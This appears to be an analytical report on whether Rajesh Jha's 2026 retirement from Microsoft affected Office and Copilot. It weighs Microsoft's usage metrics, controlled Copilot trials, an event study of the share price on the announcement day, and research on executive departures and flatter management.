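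Microsoft published none of the underlying numbers, so five times as many daily users could mean a rise from one million to five million or from four million to twenty million. Nadella also reported in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, but he did not define engagement. It might mean the number of days someone opens Copilot or the number of things they do in it.

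Microsoft also changed the measures it reported. In January, Nadella gave separate growth rates for daily users of the consumer Copilot and of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In October, just after Microsoft had combined the two products, he gave a single rate for "Copilot", and it is unclear whether that rate includes consumer users. He counted customers with over 35,000 seats in January, but those with over 50,000 from April. There are innocent reasons for each change, but together the changes make it difficult to compare the months before and after Jha's exit.

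A more informative July figure is the time customers take to go from introducing Copilot to high usage, which Microsoft defines as more than 80% of a customer's users being active each month. Nadella said this had fallen from months to days. If this is true of most customers, it is a large improvement, and most of it happened while Jha was in charge. But Nadella did not say how many customers reach that level, and someone who opens Copilot once a month counts as active.

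### What controlled trials found

The best evidence on how employees use Copilot comes from a randomised experiment that Microsoft's researchers ran with other companies, described in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon et al., 2025). Each company chose a group of employees, and a lottery gave half of them a Copilot licence. Most companies kept to this split for at least six months. Because chance decided who got Copilot, the two groups should otherwise have been alike, so later differences in their work were probably due to Copilot.

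The researchers used the records Microsoft already collects about emails, meetings and documents, so they did not have to ask people to estimate how much time they had saved. In an average week, 38% of the employees with a licence used Copilot.

That is a modest share for a product that costs $30 a month, though there are reasons to expect higher use elsewhere. Most companies kept the employees they most wanted to have Copilot out of the experiment, because anyone in it had only a 50% chance of getting the product. The companies were very large, mainly multinationals, so the result may not apply to small ones. The experiment also took place before Agent Mode and Copilot Cowork, and it did not count the use of other companies' AI tools.

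A related paper by Dillon and colleagues, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), looks at how people's work changed, using data on about 7,000 employees for email and 6,000 for meetings. For each result, it estimates the average effect of being offered a licence on all lottery winners, including those who never used Copilot, and the effect on those who used it because of the offer.

Before the experiment, employees attended about 9.9 Teams meetings a week. Those with a licence then attended 0.20 more a week than those without. Only a little over 40% of licence holders became users by the researchers' measure. If the whole effect came from these users, dividing 0.20 by their share gives about 0.46 extra meetings a week for each user on average.

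The increase in large meetings came only at the very start, and the researchers thought companies' own training sessions on Copilot had probably caused it. They found no clear change in small meetings. Employees with Copilot opened fewer individual emails, as one would expect if it was summarising them.

This pattern may arise because an employee can decide alone to read a summary instead of a long thread, but needs other people to agree to cut a meeting. If so, the benefits of Copilot may depend on how many colleagues have it, and a trial that gives it to half of a group could miss some of those benefits. Counts of emails opened and meetings attended also do not measure whether people did better work.

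Microsoft prefers to cite a more impressive result from a trial at NHS England, which runs the health service there. According to Nadella, the trial found that Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. That is almost 10% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, a very large gain for one piece of software. The NHS then decided to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. Nadella did not say how the trial measured the time or whether it had a comparison group. If employees estimated their own savings, they could easily have forgotten to subtract the time they spent correcting Copilot's mistakes.

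The trial still helped to justify one of the largest Copilot orders. It is relevant to Jha's exit mainly as evidence that big customers had decided to buy while he was still running the group or only weeks after he stopped.

### Why the quarters cannot isolate Jha's departure

Measuring the effect of Jha's departure would require knowing how Office would have done if he had stayed. Comparing the quarters before and after July would be a poor substitute even if the definitions had not changed.

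The first obstacle to seeing the effect of Jha's exit in sales is the length of customers' contracts. Hood said in January that many Microsoft 365 contracts run for three years. If customers signed them evenly over time, about one in twelve would come up for renewal in any quarter. If Jha's exit went so badly that 5% of the customers due to renew in the September quarter left instead, Microsoft would lose one twelfth of 5%, or about 0.4%, of its revenue from these contracts. Microsoft reports growth in whole percentage points, so even a serious failure could barely affect the reported figure.

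Products also take time to build. The September overhaul of Copilot included an agent that Microsoft had introduced in June, and E7 was on sale before Jha left. If his successors make worse decisions about what to build, customers might not notice until 2027, and their contracts could delay the effect on sales for another year or two.

Microsoft also raised the price of Microsoft 365 for businesses at almost the same time, in mid-2026. Office 365 for IT Pros estimated that the increase would bring in about $10 billion a year. That is about $22 a year for each of 450 million seats, and the total is roughly as much as all the Copilot seats would earn at list price. The increase would raise revenue no matter who was running Office. Its full effect will take time, since customers on long contracts often keep their old price until they renew.

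Revenue from consumer subscriptions to Microsoft 365 grew by 33% in the March quarter and by only 17% in the September quarter. The number of subscribers had been growing by only about 7%. Most of the earlier revenue growth came from a price rise, and it faded once the new price was also in the previous year's figures. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that Jha's exit hurt sales. Growth in revenue from business subscriptions will slow for the same reason in 2027.

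The AI models inside Copilot improved throughout the year, as did competing products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also reorganised the teams in March and May, before Jha left. Each of these changes could have affected sales more than his departure did.

Comparing Office with Azure, which is also part of Microsoft and sells to many of the same customers, does not show that Office fell behind because Jha left. At constant exchange rates, Azure's growth rose from 38% in the December quarter to 48% in the September quarter, a bigger acceleration than that of Microsoft 365. But Azure's growth is limited mainly by how much computing capacity Microsoft can supply, and the September change altered Azure's definition too.

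Copilot and Azure also compete for the same chips. Hood said in January that Microsoft first sets aside capacity for Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then for research, and sells the rest through Azure. When engineers made Copilot run more efficiently, they could free capacity for Azure, so improvements made in Jha's old group might appear as Azure growth.

Bad management would affect sales of new Copilot seats sooner than it would affect revenue, because customers can add seats mid-contract. An outsider would want to know how many seats Microsoft sold each quarter, how many customers later cancelled and what price they paid. Microsoft has published only a running total, which goes up to the end of June, the day before Jha handed over.

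## The share price on the day and research on executive departures

Microsoft's shares fell by 0.7% on 12 March 2026, the day it announced Jha's retirement, while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell by 1.5%. A share price can respond to a change of management much sooner than sales can, because it depends on the profits investors expect. Investors who thought Jha's exit would badly damage Office could have sold that day. But Microsoft's share price moves so much on ordinary days that only a very large reaction would have stood out.

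### How an event study works

Economists measure such reactions with an event study. They use the movement of the whole market to predict how a share would have moved without the news, and subtract the prediction from what happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

- AR is the abnormal return.
- R is the share's return on the day, meaning the change in its closing price as a percentage of the previous day's close.
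- Rm is the market's return on the same day, usually the percentage change in an index such as the S&P 500.
- b, often called beta, is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a b of 1.2 tends to fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%.
- a is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. For a single day it is usually close to zero.

Researchers normally estimate a and b by fitting a straight line that relates the share's daily returns to the market's over several months. They use only data from before the event, so that the news cannot affect the prediction.

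The abnormal return is almost never exactly zero, even on a day with no news about the company. A large fund may sell for its own reasons, or an analyst may change a forecast. Researchers therefore compare the day's abnormal return with the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns, which measures how far they usually lie from their average. By convention, a return more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero is statistically significant. Chance alone produces a return that far from zero on roughly one day in twenty.

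### The calculation for 12 March

Microsoft closed at $404.88 on 11 March and $401.86 on 12 March, a fall of 0.75%, based on prices from the market data site Stock Alarm. The S&P 500 fell 1.52% over the same period, from 6,775.80 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 3/11/2026*, 2026) to 6,672.62 (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/12/2026*, 2026).

CapEdge's *Microsoft Corporation Share Price* gave a b of 1.11 in April 2026. With a set to zero, the predicted return is 1.11 × −1.52%, or −1.69%, and the abnormal return is:

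AR = −0.75% − (−1.69%) = +0.94%

Microsoft's shares did almost one percentage point better than expected given the market's fall. Other reasonable choices of a, b and the market index give similar results. PortfoliosLab used daily prices since 1986 to calculate b as 1.17 and the average extra return as about 17% a year, or 0.07% per trading day.

| Market index | a | b | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
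|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0 | 1.11 | −1.69% | +0.94% |
| S&P 500 | 0.07% | 1.17 | −1.71% | +0.97% |
| S&P 500 | 0 | 1 | −1.52% | +0.78% |
| Nasdaq composite | 0 | 1 | −1.78% | +1.03% |

With a set to zero, the abnormal return against the S&P 500 would be negative only if b were below 0.49, meaning that Microsoft was less than half as sensitive to the market as the average large company. Both published estimates of b are more than twice 0.49.

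### How large a loss would have shown

Over the 28 trading days from 30 January to 11 March, the standard deviation of Microsoft's daily returns was 1.80%. That period excludes 29 January, when the shares fell 10% after the quarterly results.

Some of this variation came from the market, and the event study removes that part. PortfoliosLab found that the S&P 500 explained 41% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in Microsoft's returns. If that also held in early 2026, the standard deviation of the abnormal returns was 1.80% × √0.59, or about 1.38%. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 2.7 percentage points.

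The day's company news could therefore have moved Microsoft's shares by anywhere from about −1.8% to +3.6%. The estimate is positive but too imprecise to show that investors welcomed Jha's exit.

Fund Library listed 7,425,629,076 Microsoft shares, worth about $3.01 trillion at the close on 11 March. A margin of 2.7% is about $81 billion, and the range runs from a loss of about $53 billion to a gain of about $110 billion.

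If Jha's exit had cut Microsoft's value by $81 billion, the test would have had only about an even chance of giving a significant result, because random price movements could make the measured loss larger or smaller than the true one. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which would have required a loss of about $116 billion. The test would have been weaker a month earlier. NYU Stern V-Lab's *Microsoft Corp GARCH Volatility Analysis* forecast volatility of 44.58% a year for 12 February, or about 2.8% a day, which would have raised the margin from $81 billion to roughly $127 billion.

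A rough calculation shows that the method could miss a large loss. If Microsoft 365 for businesses made up the same share of Microsoft's market value as of its revenue, about 31% on GeekWire's figures, it would have been worth about $930 billion. If investors then decided that it was worth 1% less without Jha, Microsoft would lose $9.3 billion in value, but its share price would fall by only 0.3%. The business would have to lose almost 9% of its value in a day to reach the $81 billion margin.

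Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging many departures, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of departures. With share prices as noisy as Microsoft's was here, they would need about 81 departures to reduce the margin from 2.7% to 0.3%. Research on other companies is therefore more informative than Microsoft's own share price, provided those companies are similar enough to Microsoft.

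### What else moved the price

Associated Press reported that fears about the war with Iran pushed Brent crude as high as $101.59 a barrel on 12 March. Investors worried about higher inflation and fewer interest rate cuts. Shares in small companies fell more than those in large ones, with the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies down 2.1%. Microsoft uses little oil for its size and earns steady income from subscriptions, so investors may have seen it as relatively safe. That would explain a positive abnormal return even if Jha's retirement had no effect. However, the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell by more than the S&P 500, so technology shares in general did not avoid the decline.

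Investors may still have been adjusting to other software news. Oracle's shares had jumped the day before, after a strong profit report, and Microsoft had announced Copilot Cowork and the $99 subscription that Monday.

The number of shares traded is also useful evidence because it does not depend on a, b or the choice of index. Investors traded 27.3 million Microsoft shares on 12 March, according to Stock Alarm's data. Only two of the previous 28 trading days had lower volume, even though the market fell sharply that day. On 29 January, when investors got news they cared about, they traded 128.9 million. The low volume on 12 March suggests that few investors thought they had to act on the retirement, though it can't prove that the retirement was harmless.

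Some investors might have needed more than a day to react. Microsoft's shares fell by another 1.6% on 13 March, but adding a second day raises the margin of error to about 3.8 percentage points. The S&P 500 would have had to rise by almost 3% that day for the two-day abnormal loss to be statistically significant. News can also leak early, especially when a company has been planning a succession. From the close on Friday 6 March to the close on 12 March, Microsoft's shares fell by 1.7% and the S&P 500 by 1.0%. That gives an abnormal return of −0.6% over four days, with a margin of error of more than five points. The one-day estimate was positive, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

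Microsoft's shares fell after two other senior changes that winter. They fell by 5.0% the day after the company announced that Charlie Bell was giving up security, and by 3.2% on the first trading day after it announced Phil Spencer's retirement. These falls don't show that investors valued both men more than Jha, because Bell wasn't leaving the company and games are a small part of Microsoft's business. The shares had also moved by more than 2% on seven of the 28 days before Jha's announcement, so large moves near any given piece of news were likely.

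### What investors already expected

An announcement moves the price only if it surprises people. Jha was 60 and had worked at Microsoft for 35 years, so investors who followed the company may well have expected him to retire soon. Suppose his exit would reduce Microsoft's value by L, and investors already thought there was a probability p that it would happen that year. The price would already include p × L of the loss, and the announcement would take off only the rest:

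Price reaction = (1 − p) × L

If an executive's departure would reduce a company's market value by $20 billion, and investors already thought it 40% likely, the announcement would reduce the value by only $12 billion. The share-price reaction therefore understates the loss from any departure that investors expect, and retirements are among the most predictable departures.

L also depends on the successors. If investors thought the four new leaders would do just as well as Jha, L would be zero however good he had been. Microsoft announced his exit, the successors and the new reporting lines together, so the share price reflected investors' combined judgment of all three. Investors might have regretted losing Jha but liked the simpler structure, so even a large, clear reaction would not have shown how much of it was due to his departure.

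### Evidence from illness and death

Comparing a company's results before and after an executive leaves can be misleading, because boards often replace people when results are already poor. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided much of this problem by studying chief executives' hospital stays, which are rarely caused by company results. Using data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, they compared each firm's results when its chief executive was in hospital with its results under the same chief executive at other times.

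Chief executives had a significant effect on profitability and investment. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, a 2012 draft, also reported an effect on revenue. Firms' performance did not change in a similar way when other senior executives went into hospital. Similarly, in a 2010 draft that used deaths instead of illness, operating results fell after the deaths of chief executives and their close relatives, but not after the deaths of board members.

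This is the best evidence that losing Jha would do little harm, since he was a senior executive below the chief executive. But the firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), and so very different from Microsoft. In a firm of that size, the chief executive may know every large customer and approve every large purchase, while a sales director manages a handful of people. Jha ran a group that earned more than most companies.

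Whether the Danish result applies to Jha therefore depends on whether his job was more like a chief executive's or a deputy's. He ran an operation on the scale of a chief executive's and could settle disputes between product teams. But he did not run the sales force, the AI partnerships or the company's finances, and Nadella could overrule him. On balance he was closer to a deputy, with unusually wide authority over what his engineers built.

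Bennedsen and colleagues found that chief executives' hospital stays had larger effects in growing firms, in industries that depend heavily on skilled people, in family-controlled firms and when the chief executive was younger. Office was growing and software depends on skilled people, but Jha was not young and no family controls Microsoft. A hospital stay is sudden and usually leaves the job empty for a while, which should make it more disruptive than a retirement. But it is short, so it provides little evidence about decisions that take years to show results.

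Some research on large companies points the other way. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, studied large German companies that expelled Jewish chief executives and other senior managers after the Nazis came to power in 1933. The companies' share prices, dividends and returns on assets fell, and the losses lasted for years. In total, the companies lost market value equal to about 1.8% of Germany's gross national product. Managers who were highly educated or had many connections to other firms were especially hard to replace.

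Senior managers below the top can matter a lot in a large company. But some of these companies lost several managers at once, and the managers were forced out by persecution rather than retiring. Microsoft had sixteen weeks' notice of a single departure, and Jha's successors already worked for him. The finding about connections would be worrying if Microsoft's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic had depended on Jha personally, but there is no public evidence that they did.

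How easily a company can find a replacement also matters. Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2024), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, used Italian social security records to study the deaths of executives, including those well below the chief executive. Deaths harmed firms in places where few other executives worked in the same industry, but the researchers did not find the same harm where there were many. Many of the Italian firms were far smaller than Microsoft, which can recruit worldwide and had several senior people who already knew Office. If the same logic applies, Microsoft was about as well placed as any company to replace an executive, but it had much less choice if it wanted someone who had worked on Exchange, Office and Windows for decades.

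### Following managers from one firm to another

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) studied how much individual managers matter by following about 500 chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers who had each worked for at least two large US firms between 1969 and 1999. If a manager's employers consistently borrowed more or bought more companies than expected while that manager was there, they attributed the pattern to the manager.

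They first accounted for each firm's usual behaviour and for the year, then added the individual managers. This let them explain about five percentage points more of the variation in return on assets. An effect of this size matters in a company that earns billions, but most of the variation came from other things. Managers also differed in how much they invested, borrowed and spent on acquisitions.

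The firms resemble Microsoft more than Danish family businesses do, because they were large and American. The executives are a poorer match for Jha, because the method works only for people who change employers and he spent his whole career after university at Microsoft. Without a second company for comparison, the method cannot separate his style from Microsoft's.

In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Fee, Hadlock and Pierce challenged the wider conclusion. A board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, so what looks like the new manager's style may be the board's plan. They therefore separated chief executive departures that had little to do with the firm's performance, such as those due to death, illness or ordinary retirement, from those that boards probably brought about. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after the first kind of departure, but the changes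 were unusually large after the second.

This study is about chief executives, but its reasoning fits Microsoft well. If Jha simply retired, his exit alone should have changed little about what Office did. The large changes of March, May and October would then reflect what Nadella wanted, regardless of who was available to carry it out. The evidence is also consistent with Nadella wanting a different Office and finding that a retirement happened to suit him. The study can't establish which explanation is correct for a single company.

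### Planned and sudden exits

Sudden deaths are useful in event studies because nobody expects them, so the price reaction measures the full effect of losing the executive. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied the deaths of chief executives and found that some share prices rose because investors expected a better successor.

A planned exit, unlike a death, gives the company time to prepare. The person leaving can introduce successors to important customers, finish decisions that only they fully understand and explain why past projects failed. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2023), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, found that succession plans at listed US companies reduced the uncertainty around a change of chief executive. But a plan for a chief executive also reassures investors about who will run the whole company. Nadella was staying, so there was much less uncertainty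 to reduce when Jha left.

Advance notice also has drawbacks. For sixteen weeks, employees knew that Jha was leaving but did not know exactly how his successors would divide the work. During such a period, people may postpone decisions or try to please whoever they expect to be in charge next. Microsoft shortened the uncertainty by announcing most of the new structure in May.

A planned exit is also harder to study, because its effects start early. If Jha spent his last year handing decisions to Lamanna and Roslansky, any harm or benefit began before 12 March. Using that date or 1 July as the dividing line in a before-and-after comparison would place some of the effect in the "before" period.

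### Removing a layer of management

When Clarke, Davuluri and Lamanna began reporting to Nadella, Microsoft removed a layer of management between the chief executive and the people who ran the products. A separate body of research covers such changes.

Rajan and Wulf (2003) found in *The Flattening Firm* that many large US companies had done the same. The study's confidential pay data came from the consulting firm Hewitt Associates and covered about 300 companies between 1986 and 1999, according to *The Flattening Corporation* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the lowest managers responsible for a profit fell by about a quarter.

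Managers who moved closer to the top earned more and received more long-term incentives, which suggested to Rajan and Wulf that companies had really given them more authority. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat* reported that flatter companies paid lower-level managers less, and higher-level managers more, than comparable hierarchical companies did. Jha's successors either were already executive vice presidents or became so when their reporting lines changed, so Microsoft followed the pattern at least in job titles.

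The resemblance is only partial, because Rajan and Wulf's division heads were responsible for their units' profits, while Microsoft's product leaders depended on a separate sales organisation, on Azure for computing and on other companies for many of their models. Such an executive can report directly to the chief executive and still have to negotiate with several colleagues before a product reaches a customer.

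Competition is one reason companies flatten. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf studied how large US firms changed when trade liberalisation exposed them to more foreign competition. The increase in competition was bigger in some industries than in others and did not depend on how any one firm organised its managers, so the researchers could estimate its effect. Firms that faced more competition removed positions between the chief executive and the division managers, and had more people report directly to the chief executive. They also paid division managers more and linked more of that pay to results.

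Microsoft faced new competition from Anthropic's and OpenAI's office tools when it removed Jha's layer of management, so its decision fits this finding. But the companies in the study were reacting to cheaper imports around 1989, and many of them made physical goods. More importantly, while Guadalupe and Wulf explain why firms become flatter, neither they nor Rajan and Wulf show that becoming flatter improved firms' performance.

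Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2014) found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* that the group reporting to the chief executive of a large US firm grew from about five people in the mid-1980s to about ten. Most of the new members ran a function for the whole company, such as finance, law or marketing, and only a minority were general managers in charge of a business. Microsoft's change in March was less typical, because all four of Jha's successors ran products or the systems beneath them. Jacob Andreou's job, which covers one function across products that other people run, is closer to the pattern in the study.

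The main argument for removing a layer is speed. Under the old structure, an idea from Lamanna might need Jha's approval and then Nadella's. Each approval takes time, and a manager relaying the idea may leave out something important. A chief executive who hears directly from the people running the products can notice problems sooner. This matters more when the technology changes every few months, as it did in 2026.

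Nadella would also gain closer control. Wulf later argued in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that flattening a company can lead to more decisions at the top, although people often assume it gives junior managers more freedom. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, discussed Wulf's article and rejected the popular idea that technology had made hierarchy obsolete. In his view, the data did not support a general trend towards smaller and flatter firms. This contradicts Rajan and Wulf less than it seems to, because a company can remove a layer near the top and keep all the others. Nadella was already reported to be intervening in the details of AI in Office before Jha left, so he may have wanted control as much as speed.

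The arguments against are about coordination and Nadella's time. Four leaders who have to agree on shared products form six pairs that might disagree. With Jha gone, all their disputes would go to Nadella, who also had to run Azure, security, games and the relationship with OpenAI. When Andreou joined the four, the number of pairs rose to ten. Many of these disputes would never happen, and some pairs had little to argue about. But Copilot relies on Office, on the platform and increasingly on Windows, so these teams share more decisions than a manufacturer's separate divisions would.

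A chief executive can handle this load by delegating less important disputes, accepting slower decisions or using an intermediary again. Nadella had largely gone back to using an intermediary by October, when only Lamanna, Davuluri and Andreou still had to agree with one another. That left three pairs of executives who could disagree, down from ten.
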